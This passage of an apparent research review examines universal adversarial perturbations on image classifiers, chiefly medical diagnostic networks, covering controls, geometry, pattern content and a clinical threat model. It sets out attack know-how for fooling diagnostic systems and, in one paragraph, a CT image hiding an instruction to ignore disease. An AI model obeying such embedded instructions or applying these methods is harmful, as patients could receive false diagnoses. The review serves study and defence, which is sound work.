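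Another control was a random vector drawn from a 100-dimensional subspace spanned by directions that tend to fool individual images. At a norm of 2,000, it changed the predicted labels of nearly 38% of new images, compared with 10% for an ordinary random vector and 85% for the universal pattern. The vector is only partly random, because finding the subspace requires the model. Comparing the three results separates the benefit of using a good subspace from the benefit of finding the best direction within it.

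Wang and colleagues ran a similar comparison on tissue images. Perturbations fitted to individual images reduced the accuracy on those images from 97.4% to zero but left it at 95.0% on new ones. A pattern fitted to one tissue class cut the accuracy on new images of that class to 29.8% and had little effect on other classes. Only a pattern computed from all the classes reduced accuracy across the whole test set.

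The most informative missing control for a targeted attack is probably a pattern computed for another class. For example, a researcher could add the melanoma pattern to the skin images and count how many change to "mole". If the mole pattern produced the same count, the attack would be disrupting the classifier without steering it towards the target. This is unlikely for the X-rays, because the same network has high success rates for opposite targets, and no single pattern could send 95% of images to "normal" and 95% to "pneumonia". For the normal retina target on VGG16, however, the success rate is only 32.4%, which a general disturbance could produce.

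Patterns computed for another network can partly replace structured noise as a control. Hirano and colleagues tested the targeted patterns from Inception V3 on other architectures, and success rates were almost equal to the baselines. These patterns had the right size and came from the same method, so the high rates on Inception V3 can't be due to a texture that confuses every medical classifier. In Radji's non-targeted experiment, however, patterns computed for VGG-16 and VGG-19 worked almost as well on VGG-11 as its own pattern did.

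### Draws, ranks and standard errors

The number of random patterns a control needs depends on how much their success rates vary. In the Inception v3 experiment, the rates for all 10,000 random-sign patterns were within two percentage points of each other, so one pattern would have been enough. A single Perlin noise pattern would have been nearly worthless as a control, because the rates spanned 47 points. Hirano and colleagues and Koga and Takemoto report one control rate for each case and no spread. Omitting the spread is probably harmless for static, but would not be for smooth noise.

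The average random draw is also too weak a baseline. An attack is the best result of a long search, so it's natural to compare it with the best of many random draws, chosen on the images the attacker used and tested on new ones. For Perlin noise, the best draw reached 73.2%, against a median of 57.7%. For random signs, the best of 10,000 draws was less than one percentage point above the median.

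The best random draw has to be a single pattern applied to all the images. Co and colleagues also found that 46.8% of images were mislabelled under at least one of the 10,000 random-sign patterns. That figure describes an attacker who can pick a different pattern for each image, so it is the wrong control for a universal attack.

A rank test compares the attack's success rate on the test images with those of 99 random patterns. If the attack were no different from a random pattern, it would have a one in 100 chance of ranking first, so first place corresponds to p = 0.01. If k of the 99 do at least as well as the attack, then p = (k + 1)/100. In the two-pixel example, about 32 of the 99 would tie with the computed pattern, giving a p of about 0.33. On 340 X-rays, the test takes 33,660 classifications, far fewer than the million or more in a full run of the black-box search. To test whether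 a search does better than random guessing with the same effort, each of the 99 random patterns would have to be the best of thousands of draws.

The choice of test images adds its own uncertainty. The standard error of a rate p measured on N independent images is

√(p(1 − p)/N).

The standard error is 2.7 percentage points for a rate near 50% on 340 X-rays, about 1.1 points for the moles, and about 0.9 for the normal retina. If the attack and the control are treated as separate samples, the standard error of their gap is about 1.4 times as large, and the gaps in the five failed cases are all within about 1.2 standard errors of zero. The true standard errors are probably larger, because some skin photographs show the same lesion and some retinal scans may come from the same eye.

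However, the attack and the control use the same images, so a paired comparison can be more precise. For normal X-rays on ResNet50, the attack put about 183 of the 340 images in the target class and the control about 196. If 13 images were classified as "normal" only under the control and none only under the attack, a split that lopsided would happen by chance about twice in 10,000 tries, so the attack would have done worse than the control. If 53 images were "normal" only under the control and 40 only under the attack, the gap would still be 13 images, but it would be only about 1.4 standard errors and could easily be chance. The published percentages fit both cases, and telling them apart requires each image's label under both patterns.

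### When an attack does no better than noise

A failed attack is weak evidence that a classifier is robust, because the search may simply have missed a pattern that works. The networks in the black-box study allow a direct check, since Hirano and colleagues had already attacked them with gradients. The table shows both success rates in per cent for the five failed cases, with controls in brackets:

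| Target and network | Black-box search | Gradient attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mole, Inception V3 | 63.8 (64.8) | 93.3 (65.6) |
| Normal retina, Inception V3 | 27.3 (27.2) | 84.1 (25.7) |
| Normal retina, ResNet50 | 28.6 (28.3) | 84.9 (25.8) |
| Normal retina, VGG16 | 25.1 (26.5) | 32.4 (25.4) |
| Normal X-ray, ResNet50 | 53.8 (57.6) | 95.7 (53.5) |

In four of the five cases, a strong pattern existed but the black-box search didn't find it. For the mole and the X-ray, the gradient attack used the same norm and half the budget, so its pattern was well within the search's size limit. The retina budgets are harder to compare because the norms differ, but the gradient attack typically changed each value by at most 3 levels, while the search could change each by up to 20.

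The gap is even larger for non-targeted attacks. On ResNet50, the search changed only 5.5% of the retinal labels with a Euclidean budget of 8%, while the gradient attack changed 71.2% with a budget of 6%.

These comparisons don't show whether the search was too short or the smooth waves were too restrictive. A gradient pattern can use fine detail that no sum of 784 smooth waves can reproduce. If the attack needs that detail, even a perfect search over those waves would fail. Both explanations are about limits of the attack, so neither is a reason to trust the classifier.

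Gradient-based attacks can also fail. Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022), in *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, computed patterns for the medical networks from ordinary photographs. Most had targeted success rates above 90%, but with melanoma as the target on ResNet50, the rate was about 10%, no better than noise. The black-box search, which used skin images and no gradients, reached 81.2% for the same target and network at the same norm ratio, so the low rate doesn't show that ResNet50 resists attacks towards melanoma.

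In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a set of guidelines for testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call robustness a negative goal, because a defence is effective only if no attack can get past it. They warn that running existing attacks with default settings is not enough, since even the best available attacks may work poorly on a new system. For example, some defences distort a model's gradients, which makes gradient attacks fail, but the harmful perturbations still exist and an attacker can find them with queries or a different loss. Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to try hard to break their own defence with several different, carefully tuned attacks.

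The same guidelines explain why random testing can't rule out adversarial failures. If a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. Similarly, Inception v3 withstands 10,000 random-sign patterns but is fooled by a computed one.

A researcher whose attack does no better than the random control can run some simple checks before drawing conclusions about the classifier. If the target scores hardly rose even on the images used to build the perturbation, the search made little progress. If they rose on those images but not on new ones, the perturbation probably overfitted. The researcher can also raise the perturbation budget. A search that still fails when the changes are large enough to hide the original image is almost certainly faulty.

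The normal retina on VGG16 is the only failure that might reflect real resistance to attack. The gradient attack beat its control by only seven points there, and the black-box search didn't beat its control at all. But neither attack was tuned for this case, and a gradient method that averages over all the images, or restarts from several seeds, might do better.

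## Why an optimised perturbation succeeds where a random one fails

A classifier can be very sensitive to changes in an image along a few directions and barely affected by changes along the rest. An attack searches for the sensitive directions, which random noise nearly always misses. The difference in effect is easy to calculate for a classifier that only computes a weighted sum of the pixel values.

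### The linear case

Take a classifier with two labels that computes the score w·x + b. Here w is a list of d weights, one for each pixel value in the image x, and w·x is the sum of the pixel values multiplied by their weights. The classifier outputs "pneumonia" if the score is above zero. Adding a pattern v changes the score by

w·v = ‖w‖ ‖v‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between w and v, seen as directions in d dimensions. The image x does not appear in this formula, so the pattern has the same effect on every image. Among patterns of length ε, the one pointing along w raises the score most, by ε‖w‖.

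If the first coordinate axis points along w, then cos θ for a random pattern of the same length is the first coordinate of a random point on the unit sphere. The squares of the point's d coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry they have the same average, so each averages 1/d. The root-mean-square value of cos θ is therefore 1/√d, and the random pattern typically changes the score by ε‖w‖/√d. The step along w changes it √d times as much.

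In the two-pixel example the factor is √2, with a change of 15 for the computed pattern and typically 10.6 for a random one. For a greyscale X-ray of 299 by 299 pixels, d is 89,401 and the factor is 299. If such an X-ray lies at a Euclidean distance of 100 from the boundary between the two labels, a computed step of length 100 reaches the boundary. Hirano and colleagues allowed a length of about 815 for X-rays, but a random step that long typically moves the image only 2.7 towards the boundary or away from it. To cover the distance of 100, a typical random step would need a length of 29,900, which is nearly three quarters of the average norm of an X-ray.

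Drawing more random patterns hardly helps. With this many dimensions, cos θ multiplied by √d follows a normal distribution almost exactly, so the chance that a random direction has at least 2% of the computed step's effect is about one in a billion.

The factor changes if the budget limits each pixel value instead. The best pattern then moves every value by the full limit, up or down according to the sign of its weight. Its effect is (|w₁| + … + |w_d|)/‖w‖ times that of a pattern with random signs. This factor is 1 if the classifier uses a single pixel value and √d if all the weights are equally large. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) derives the same factor, up to a constant, for noise drawn uniformly from within the limit. For a weight vector with a random direction, the factor over random signs is about 0.80√d, or 239 for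 the X-ray.

Franceschi and colleagues also covered Gaussian noise with correlated values, such as smooth noise. For this noise, the factor depends on how well the noise aligns with w. If a classifier's weights formed a smooth pattern made entirely of the 784 waves in the black-box search, random mixtures of those waves would be at a disadvantage by a factor of only √784, or 28, instead of 299. A smooth attack should therefore be compared with a smooth random control.

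### From linear classifiers to deep networks

Deep networks are not linear, but the boundary between two labels may still be nearly flat close to an image. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved how much the √d argument then carries over. Let r* be the smallest perturbation that changes the label of one particular image. Draw m random directions, and let r_S be the smallest perturbation that changes the label using only combinations of those directions. For linear classifiers, with high probability,

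‖r_S‖ ≈ √(d/m) ‖r*‖.

Along a single random direction (m = 1), an attacker needs a perturbation √d times the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation. An attacker who can optimise within 894 random directions, a hundredth of the 89,401 dimensions, needs one only ten times that smallest size. A search can therefore succeed even when it is limited to a random 1% of the dimensions.

For curved boundaries, the theorem gives the bounds

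0.875 √ζ₁ √(d/m) ‖r*‖ ≤ ‖r_S‖ ≤ 1.45 √ζ₂ √(d/m) ‖r*‖,

where ζ₁ and ζ₂ depend on m and on the accepted probability of failure. Both are close to 1 when m is at least a few hundred, but they leave a wide range when m is 1. The bounds hold if every nearby boundary satisfies

κ × (distance from the image to that boundary) ≤ (0.2/ζ₂)(m/d).

The curvature κ is one divided by the radius of the largest ball that fits against the boundary, on either side, at the point where the boundary bends most sharply. For one random direction and d = 89,401, that radius must be at least 447,000 times the distance from the image to the boundary.

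Fawzi and colleagues checked the formula on four networks, with 1,000 images each and random subspaces as small as a hundredth of the full dimension. The measured ratio of ‖r_S‖ to ‖r*‖ was on average between 1.00 and 1.10 times the prediction. They drew two-dimensional slices of the boundary rather than measuring κ itself, and the curvature in one set of slices met the condition for m = d/1000, which is much easier to meet than the condition for m = 1. The formula therefore has good experimental support for random subspaces, but the guarantee for single random directions assumes a flatness that nobody has confirmed.

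The theorem also concerns one image at a time. It compares random noise with the smallest perturbation for that image, which usually fails on other images. In their CaffeNet experiments, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated that random noise would need a norm of about 20,000 to change the label of most images. Dividing by √d, which is about 390 for these images, gives roughly 50 for an image-specific perturbation. Their universal pattern had a norm of 2,000, about 40 times that of an image-specific perturbation and a tenth that of the noise.

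### Boundaries that line up across images

For a linear classifier, one direction works for every image because the single decision boundary is flat. A deep network's boundary can face a different direction near each image. The smallest perturbation that moves an image to the boundary meets it at a right angle, so the perturbation's direction, called the normal, shows which way the boundary faces at that point.

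If the normals for different images pointed evenly in all d dimensions, the average of (v·n)² over the normals n would be ‖v‖²/d for every pattern v, so no pattern could beat random noise by that measure. But if the normals all lay within an m-dimensional subspace, the average for a random pattern drawn from that subspace would be ‖v‖²/m, and its typical |v·n| would be √(d/m) times that of ordinary noise of the same norm.

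Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the normals for CaffeNet on ImageNet's validation images and collected them in a matrix. Its singular values show how much of the normals lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. These values fell much more quickly than those of a matrix of random directions, so the normals share a relatively small number of dimensions. The partly random control described earlier used the 100 leading directions, and its success on new images suggests that the normals near those images share these dimensions too.

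A follow-up paper, *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017), turned this observation into a theorem. It assumes that the boundaries are locally flat, that every image is at distance 1 from its boundary, and that the normals lie in m dimensions. Then there is a pattern v of length at most √(em)/δ, with e ≈ 2.718, such that for at least a fraction 1 − δ of the images, either adding or subtracting v changes the label. This length grows with √m, whereas the length needed for random noise grows with √d, where d is the number of input dimensions.

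In a linear classifier with L classes, the normals to the decision boundaries span at most L − 1 dimensions. That would be one, three and six dimensions for the three diagnostic tasks, compared with 999 for ImageNet. If the diagnostic networks behaved at all like linear classifiers, this would help explain why small patterns work so well on them. With only two classes, the direction that moves one X-ray towards "pneumonia" would move every X-ray towards it, so a universal pattern would be as efficient as an image-specific one.

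The flat model explains much less for ImageNet. With m = 999 and a goal of fooling the classifier on 80% of images, the theorem's upper bound on the pattern's length is 260 times the distance to the boundary. The pattern actually found was about 40 times that distance, and random noise needs about 390 times. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that the normals of deep networks usually span more dimensions than there are classes, which makes the bound even weaker.

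Their fuller explanation is the curvature of the decision boundary. Suppose the nearest boundary point is at distance 1. If the boundary is flat, a step parallel to it never crosses it. If the boundary bends around the image in a circle of radius 100, a step in the same direction crosses it at a distance of about 14. The second theorem assumes m shared dimensions in which the boundary bends towards nearly all images, with curvature of at least κ. A perturbation of length roughly 1/(κ√m) + 1/√κ then changes most labels, even if the normals at different images are unrelated. The result depends on this assumption, but the team reports finding such shared directions in deep networks, and random vectors drawn from them worked as universal perturbations.

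This can be consistent with the near-flat boundaries of the 2016 theorem, because a boundary can be almost flat in random directions and curved in a few special ones. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, found this pattern on CIFAR-10, using a method that corrects errors in earlier curvature estimates. For 50 images, the nearby boundary was clearly more curved in the directions where it lay closest to the image than in random directions.

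Paiton and colleagues also found that in ordinarily trained networks, the average curvature near the images tended to be negative, meaning that the boundary bends away from the image. This is harder to reconcile with the curvature account, but it doesn't refute the theorem, which needs only some directions of positive curvature, and every boundary point had some. However, they chose the directions separately for each image, so it remains unclear whether different images share the positively curved ones.

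### Directions that belong to a class

Shared boundaries explain why one pattern can change many labels, but a targeted attack must change them to the same class. The dominant labels of non-targeted attacks were the first sign that this happens readily. For GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew an arrow from each class to the label that most of its images received after the attack. The arrows formed separate clusters, and nearly all the arrows in each cluster led to a single label. The team suggested that dominant labels occupy large regions of image space, but did not measure the regions.

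In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) looked for directions tied to a class chosen in advance. They moved images of other classes to the nearest boundary with the chosen class and averaged the boundary's curvature at those points. Moving images along the most positively curved directions pushed them into the class, the most negatively curved directions pushed them out, and the flat directions had little effect. Faint diamond-shaped stripes made one CIFAR-10 network classify a deer, and almost any other image, as a frog. Similar directions existed for the other nine classes, so the target doesn't have to be a dominant label.

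They plotted the share of images converted into the class separately from the share of the class's own images that stayed there, so the baseline did not inflate the result. They also found that the class score was roughly the sum of two parts, one depending on the image's component along the special direction and the other on everything else in the image. The stripes therefore add about the same amount to the "frog" score whatever the picture shows, much as in the linear case. Unlike in the linear case, subtracting the stripes often worked as well as adding them, as would happen if the boundary bent towards the image on both sides.

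### What the pattern contains

In 2020, Zhang, Benz and colleagues argued in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* that a universal pattern carries the dominant features and the image acts as noise. They fed VGG-19 an image, a pattern and their sum, then compared the three lists of raw class scores by their correlation, which is 1 when two lists rise and fall together exactly and 0 when they are unrelated.

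The first test of the measure used 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs added together. In 445 pairs, the network gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs, and in 96% of those, that photograph's scores correlated more strongly with the sum's than the other photograph's did. With moderate random noise, the scores of a photograph and its noisy version still had a correlation of 0.91. When a universal pattern targeting "sea lion" was added to a photograph, the correlation between the photograph's scores and the sum's was close to zero, and the sum's scores followed those of the pattern alone. Image-specific perturbations also changed the label, but their own scores correlated only weakly with the sum's.

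A successful attack has to make the classifier's scores less similar to those for the original image, so the near-zero correlation alone is weak evidence. The comparison with image-specific perturbations is more informative because both kinds of attack succeed, but only the universal pattern produces similar scores with or without an image. The main analysis used one photograph and one target class, with further cases in a supplement.

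If the images are only noise, an attacker should be able to compute the pattern from almost any photographs. Zhang and colleagues tested this with three collections that have nothing to do with ImageNet's classes as such. The table gives the targeted success rates on ImageNet in per cent, averaged over eight target classes, for patterns computed from each collection:

| Network | ImageNet | COCO (everyday scenes) | VOC (objects) | Places365 (scenery) |
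|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 48.6 | 47.2 | 46.9 | 42.6 |
| GoogLeNet | 59.9 | 59.8 | 58.9 | 60.0 |
| VGG-16 | 75.0 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 73.4 |
| VGG-19 | 71.6 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 64.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 66.3 | 65.7 | 65.2 | 62.5 |

The largest loss is about seven points. Weng and colleagues likewise found little difference between ImageNet and COCO as training data. Patterns that Minagi and colleagues computed from ordinary photographs mostly worked on medical classifiers, but patterns computed from white images or Gaussian noise did worse. The background seems to need the statistics of real photographs, so calling it "noise" is an overstatement.

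Sun and colleagues measured the entropy of the activity at each layer of the networks. Entropy is low when a few artificial neurons account for most of the activity. Perturbed and clean images had similar entropy in the early layers, but in the deep layers the perturbed images had much lower entropy, close to that of the pattern fed in by itself. This fits the idea that the pattern dominates the network's activity, but it is weaker evidence than the correlations, because two images can have the same entropy while activating different neurons.

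Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, compared targeted universal and image-specific patterns made with the same gradient method, working mainly with ten broad classes of ImageNet photographs. When magnified, the universal patterns contained shapes such as bird heads and car outlines, while the image-specific ones had no recognisable shapes. When the team cut 64 random patches from a universal pattern and tested each alone, the patches that looked most like the target class had the highest success rates. The team judged this resemblance by eye, and Jetley and colleagues saw no clear link between their own patterns and the classes.

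Universal patterns also kept some of their effect when Park and colleagues shifted them sideways or up and down, whereas the success rate of image-specific patterns fell to the 10% expected by chance after a shift of more than eight pixels. This difference is not very surprising, because a universal pattern has to work on both a photograph and a shifted copy of it. For a network whose output depends little on position, shifting the photograph is equivalent to shifting the pattern the other way.

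Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed five patterns for GoogLeNet and called them diverse because the cosine of the angle between any two was at most 0.1. Park and colleagues objected that patterns can have similar content and still differ pixel by pixel, for instance if the same shapes appear in different places. The √d argument gives another reason to doubt that the patterns were diverse. Unrelated directions in 150,528 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.003, so a value near 0.1 would indicate considerable similarity.

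The evidence so far suggests that universal patterns carry features of the target class. Park and colleagues next tested whether those features help to classify real photographs. They gave each training photograph a random new label, added a pattern targeting that label, and trained a new network on the result. Because the labels were random, only the patterns connected the images to them. Networks trained with image-specific patterns classified 74.5% of unaltered photographs correctly, but those trained with universal patterns classified only 23.2% correctly, compared with 10% expected by chance. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 64.3% and 23.3%.

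They then varied the number of photographs that each pattern had to work on:

| Photographs per pattern | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the new network | 74.5% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 57.4% | 34.3% | 21.8% | 19.1% |

Recognisable shapes appeared only from about 64 photographs upwards, when most of the useful information had already gone.

Using more universal patterns raised the accuracy only marginally, which suggests that repetition wasn't the main obstacle to learning from them. Image-specific patterns at half the size still gave 76.6%, compared with 57.1% for patterns shared by pairs of photographs, so sharing a pattern's budget doesn't seem to explain the gap. The signal behind the 23.2% comes partly from faint traces of the features that people use, such as shape, and not only from fragile cues peculiar to networks. Accuracy dropped from 26.5%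 to 19.1% in a version where those traces pointed to the wrong labels.

A targeted universal pattern therefore contains a "feature" that the attacked network classifies as the target class, almost regardless of the image, but this feature is only weakly related to what distinguishes the class in real photographs. The "sea lion" pattern of Zhang and colleagues contained sea lion-like shapes, yet its targeted success rate on networks from other families never exceeded 1.7%. A network that Park and colleagues had trained to resist perturbations did not respond to an ordinary network's "bird" pattern at any strength they tried.

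Jetley and colleagues argue that the vulnerable directions are the ones a network uses to classify, so suppressing them reduces accuracy. This is compatible with the weak signal in the training experiment, because one network can depend on a cue even if another network learns very little from it.

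## The argument that high success makes a diagnostic classifier unsafe

Papers on universal perturbations often go straight from a high success rate to a warning about clinical use. Hirano and colleagues, for example, write that adversaries can obtain any diagnosis they want. Getting from the rate to the conclusion that a diagnostic classifier is unsafe takes six premises:

1. The designed pattern causes the change in the classifier's output, rather than the mix of classes or noise in general.
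2. Nobody notices the pattern in the image.
3. An attacker can compute the pattern with the access they have.
4. The attacker can add it before the classifier reads the image, and has a reason to.
5. The changed output changes a patient's care, or a payment or approval that depends on it.
6. Defences don't stop the attack.

The success rate, compared with its baseline and random control, directly supports only premise 1. The perturbation budget is relevant to premise 2, although a pattern with a small norm can still be visible. Premise 3 depends on model access, and premise 6 depends on how far a defence lowers the success rate. The success rate is irrelevant to premises 4 and 5, which are about hospitals, insurers and the people who work in them.

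All six premises also have to hold for the same attacker. A technician who can alter scans but can't compute a pattern doesn't pose this threat, and neither does a researcher who can compute one but has no access to a hospital.

### Who would gain from a false diagnosis

The best-known account of motives is a policy article in *Science*, *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* by Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019), which starts with financial incentives. In the United States, doctors and hospitals earn more when insurers approve more claims, insurers save money when they approve fewer, and insurers already use machine learning to process billing codes. Many doctors adjust their records accordingly. Some bill for a more expensive service than they performed, a practice called upcoding. Others choose among truthful codes. For example, the Endocrine Society's website advised doctors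 treating patients with obesity to bill for the component diseases of "metabolic syndrome" instead of the syndrome itself, because insurers tend to reject claims that combine it with obesity.

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues expect the same contest to spread to images. Suppose an insurer pays for removing a mole only if a classifier labels the photograph as melanoma. A dishonest dermatologist might first send in photographs of other patients' melanomas. If the insurer then checks that each photograph shows the right patient, the dermatologist might next add a perturbation to the patient's real photograph.

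An earlier preprint, *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* by Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2018), describes several such schemes:

| Attacker | Altered image | Wanted output | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist | photograph of a harmless mole | melanoma | payment for surgery |
| Company testing a cancer drug | chest scan in a clinical trial | a good response to treatment | approval of the drug |
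| Insurer | retinal photograph with mild disease | no disease that needs treatment | fewer operations to pay for |
| Eye doctor | every retinal photograph from one camera | disease | more positive cases |

In each scheme the attacker handles the images as part of their work and doesn't need to break into a system. The first scheme has a realistic motive. The preprint cites a Florida dermatologist who received a 22-year prison sentence after more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. Motives can also be benign, since a doctor who is sure that a patient needs a treatment might be tempted to manipulate an algorithm into approving it.

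However, all four schemes assume that an algorithm's reading of an image decides a payment or an approval. In a blog post published with the *Science* article, *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019), Finlayson explicitly called the imaging attacks hypothetical because he could find no insurer or regulator using image classifiers for approvals. For that reason, the article gave billing codes more room than the preprint had. He also thought it unlikely that attackers would try to injure patients, since people had known how to hack pacemakers for over a decade and few had felt motivated to do it. In Axios' *A blind spot for medical AI* (2019), he added that there were far more effective ways to kill a person.

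### Simpler ways to the same result

Someone who can alter a scan can usually tamper in other ways that take no knowledge of gradients, such as replacing the scan with another patient's, deleting it, or changing the classifier's answer after it has been computed. The radiology society RSNA warns, in a release about language models, that an attacker who exploits the systems around a model could manipulate image analysis results.

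Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) make the general version of this objection in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They looked for a real product or service where an attacker's altered input would have to be indistinguishable from the original to people, and found no compelling example. In their best-known illustration, researchers had designed subtle alterations that make a self-driving car misread a stop sign, but an attacker could simply knock the sign over. Subtlety may help an attacker by making the attack easier to deny and letting it run longer, but these benefits don't make it necessary.

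Finlayson and colleagues explain in their preprint why someone attacking a medical classifier might perturb an image rather than substitute another or edit the result. Retinal photographs, X-rays and skin images are often as distinctive as fingerprints, so a program can flag a substitute by comparing it with the patient's earlier images or with everything a clinic has already submitted. A perturbation leaves those personal features in place. If someone instead changes the result from "normal" to "pneumonia" in the database, an audit can expose the change by running the classifier again on the stored scan, whereas a perturbed scan produces "pneumonia" every time.

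This answer works only where such checks exist, and an attacker can still choose between illegal methods and merely dubious ones. Finlayson expected that many doctors who would never submit a manipulated image would be comfortable choosing the most favourable of several photographs or rotating one slightly. Rotation alone can change a classifier's prediction, and a dermatologist can hold the camera at any angle. So even where the incentive is strong, a computed noise pattern isn't the obvious first choice.

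A universal pattern's advantage is convenience. Once the attacker has the pattern, it takes only a few lines of code to add it to images as they pass from the archive to the classifier. The pattern also keeps working until someone replaces or retrains the model, and hospitals can be slow to do either. As late as 2013, most US hospitals still coded diseases with a system published in 1978.

### Getting the pattern into the image

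The three main places to add a pattern are in front of the camera, on the network that carries the image, and in the files waiting for the classifier. The 2019 CT-GAN study showed that the network route is practical. In a covert test on a working hospital's network, the researchers intercepted CT scans and altered them in transit.

A simple precaution is to compute a hash of the image when the scanner takes it and again when the file reaches the classifier. A hash is a short code that changes if any pixel changes, so comparing the two would expose any pattern added in between, however faint. Finlayson and colleagues suggested in 2019 that rules for hospital laboratories could require this check.

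That safeguard would not help against an eye doctor who sticks something on the lens, since the first image would already contain the alteration. The preprint tested a digital version of this, using visible patches optimised to work on any image and at varying positions, sizes and angles. Accuracy fell from 91.0% to 0.3% for retinal photographs, from 94.9% to zero for chest X-rays and from 87.6% to zero for skin images. As a control, the team pasted in patches made from real images that the model assigned most confidently to the target class. Accuracy was then 78.5%, 92.1% and 67.5% respectively, so covering part of the picture explains little of the drop. But the team did not put a patch on an actual lens, and anyone who looked at the pictures would see the patches.

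### Attacks that have happened

Criminals break into medical imaging systems. In November 2026, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported that attackers had used an autonomous AI platform called Cairn to find an unknown flaw in a medical imaging application, and had taken control of a server through it (*黑客利用AI工具发现医疗软件零日漏洞，成功控制目标服务器*, 2026). Earlier that month, *FDA Recalls IntelePACS Software Over Cyber Risk* (Yesil, 2026) described a recall of widely used imaging software over a critical security flaw. *Radiology vs. ransomware* (Healthcare in Europe, 2026) calls radiology departments particularly vulnerable.

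These cases make it more plausible that an outsider could reach the images, but they don't show that the outsider would then perturb them. Criminals can make money from theft and disruption without causing a false diagnosis. In the 2024 attack on Synnovis, a company that runs laboratory tests for London hospitals, they stole and published data, and the disruption forced hospitals to cancel appointments, according to NHS England's *Synnovis cyber incident*.

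No confirmed adversarial attack on a deployed diagnostic classifier is known. Finlayson and colleagues knew of none in 2019. The only apparent exception since then comes from an unsigned web page, AI Security Wire's *Incident Report*, which describes a universal perturbation that hid findings on 340 to 400 chest X-rays at an English hospital trust in 2026. The page does not name the trust or the software company, and no known public statement from the health service or a regulator supports it. Its details are also somewhat inconsistent. The pattern was reportedly designed to produce confident negative results, but the company reportedly noticed it because the scores had drifted to the middle of the range.

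The absence of known cases is weaker evidence that these attacks don't happen than it seems, because a successful one would leave a plausible scan and a plausible answer. Still, spammers and billing fraudsters also try to go unnoticed, and they have left ample evidence.

Newer models may be easier to attack through the image. Behrends reports in *Poisoned pixels, phishing, prompt injection* that speakers at a European radiology congress in 2026 discussed a CT image with a hidden written instruction to ignore the disease and call the organ healthy. This attack works on models that read text in images, but not on the convolutional networks in the 2021 experiments, which can't follow instructions.

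### Resizing, compression and rotation

A pattern added early has to survive any later processing of the image before it reaches the classifier. Hirano and colleagues avoided this problem by adding their pattern to images already reduced to 299 by 299 pixels. An attacker altering images in the archive would have to enlarge the pattern to the full size of the scan and rely on the classifier's own resizing to restore it.

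Ordinary universal patterns can be fragile. Xu and Singh (2022), in *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, altered non-targeted patterns at random before adding them to photographs, as would happen to a sticker on a camera. They then counted how often the altered pattern still changed more than 60% of Inception-v3's predictions:

| Change to the pattern | Ordinary pattern | Pattern computed to withstand it |
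|---|---|---|
| Shift of up to 2 pixels | 35.9% | 97.1% |
| Rotation up to 5°, rescaling up to 5%, slight change in brightness and contrast | 22.3% | 96.1% |
| Rotation up to 20° | 0.0% | 93.2% |
| Rotation up to 10°, with slight shifting, shearing, rescaling and change in brightness and contrast | 0.0% | 86.4% |

These percentages are shares of random alterations, not success rates on images. A figure of 0.0% means that the ordinary pattern never cleared the 60% bar, though it may still have had some effect. An attacker can address this by applying random alterations while computing the pattern, so that the search keeps only what survives them. The attacker doesn't have to know the exact processing in advance. A pattern computed with a general mixture of colour, spatial and frequency changes cleared the bar in 73.3% of cases after JPEG compression, which was not used in computing it. A pattern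 computed to withstand only artificial fog cleared it in 3.9%.

*The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* used the same approach to make its band-shaped pattern, applying it to simulated resizing, compression and screenshots. The pattern's success rate was about 35%, but the detector already called 5.5% of the generated pictures real without it, so the pattern converted at least about 31% of the rest. The band covered only 22% of the picture's height, so a full-size pattern could probably convert more.

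Both studies used everyday photographs. Medical images should be easier to attack in one respect, since technicians take them in standard positions and with standard exposure. The published success rates are therefore a fair guide for a pattern added to the classifier's input file, but too high for the same pattern added in the archive or in front of the lens. An attacker who planned for the processing between those points and the classifier could probably recover much of the difference.

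### Whether a wrong output changes care

The effect of a false label depends on who acts on it. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the first device that makes a diagnosis from images without a clinician's interpretation. It examines retinal photographs for damage caused by diabetes, and either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another screening in 12 months. A patient who receives a false negative from such a device misses a referral unless something else brings them back.

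Most devices instead give their answer to a clinician who also sees the image. Since the perturbation leaves the signs of disease visible, an independent reading is good protection, but rules that require a review don't guarantee one. Fortune (2025) reported on an AI tool that added false information to a British patient's medical record. A clinician must check the output of tools in that category first, but the practice apparently failed to correct the errors. The tool didn't classify images, and one case can't show how often checks fail, but premise 5 depends on failures of this kind.

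Clinicians are also least able to overrule the classifier when the correct diagnosis is unclear, and specialists disagree about many moles and scans. An attacker who perturbs only borderline images, as the preprint by Finlayson and colleagues suggests, produces diagnoses that a reviewer would find reasonable.

Other software only sets the order in which a radiologist reads scans. The LungIMPACT trial tested this at five hospital trusts in England. Clinical Services Journal's *AI-driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis* reports that flagging abnormal chest X-rays for early review didn't significantly shorten the time to a cancer diagnosis. If correct flags made so little difference, removing them would probably do limited harm. An attack could still be worse than having no software, because it could push one patient behind everyone whose scan was flagged.

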